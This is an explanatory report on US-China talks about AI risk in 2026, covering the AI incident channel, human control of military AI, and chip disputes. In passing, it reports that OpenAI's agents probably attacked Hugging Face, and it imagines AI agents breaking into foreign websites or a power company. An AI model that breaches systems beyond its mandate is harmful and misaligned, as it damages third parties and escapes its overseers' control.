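The American and Chinese governments haven't tried anything as ambitious as inspections. They first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023. A disappointing meeting followed in Switzerland, where the Chinese delegation kept returning to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". But in November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

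The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. Officials then began to discuss an emergency channel for AI. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, as UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. Including AI in the trade talks makes it easier to exchange a concession on safety for one on chips or tariffs, but a dispute over chips can disrupt the safety talks.

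At their summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. The American statement uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, Bessent suggested that the talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government. The agreement does not limit what either country may build.

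In its announcement, the White House didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an obvious trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

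A channel like this could ease the security dilemma in a crisis. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered it. But a government can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. During that time, an American official could have truthfully told Beijing that the government hadn't ordered the attack, but not who had carried it out.

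Triolo therefore thinks each country first needs rules making its own AI companies report serious incidents. There may be more support for this in China than for a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December, leading Chinese experts rejected the calls by Amodei and Altman to slow AI development, DonanımHaber reports. But Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. These experts were not officials making an offer, however.

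Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that people should "always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't act alone in "major military actions". The first promise is much broader, since armies also make countless minor decisions. No written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

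Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. These statements are compatible if the guardrails are a private arrangement between the two governments, but they leave little room for the inspectors that a serious limit would need.

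The meeting was three days after Washington announced new restrictions on rented chips. China threatened countermeasures but kept talking, which is mildly encouraging. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports an economist's explanation that Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of preventing further controls. If so, China may value the AI talks partly as a way to protect its chip supply.

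UDN reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published any result. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will have to divide their time between AI and the tariff truce.
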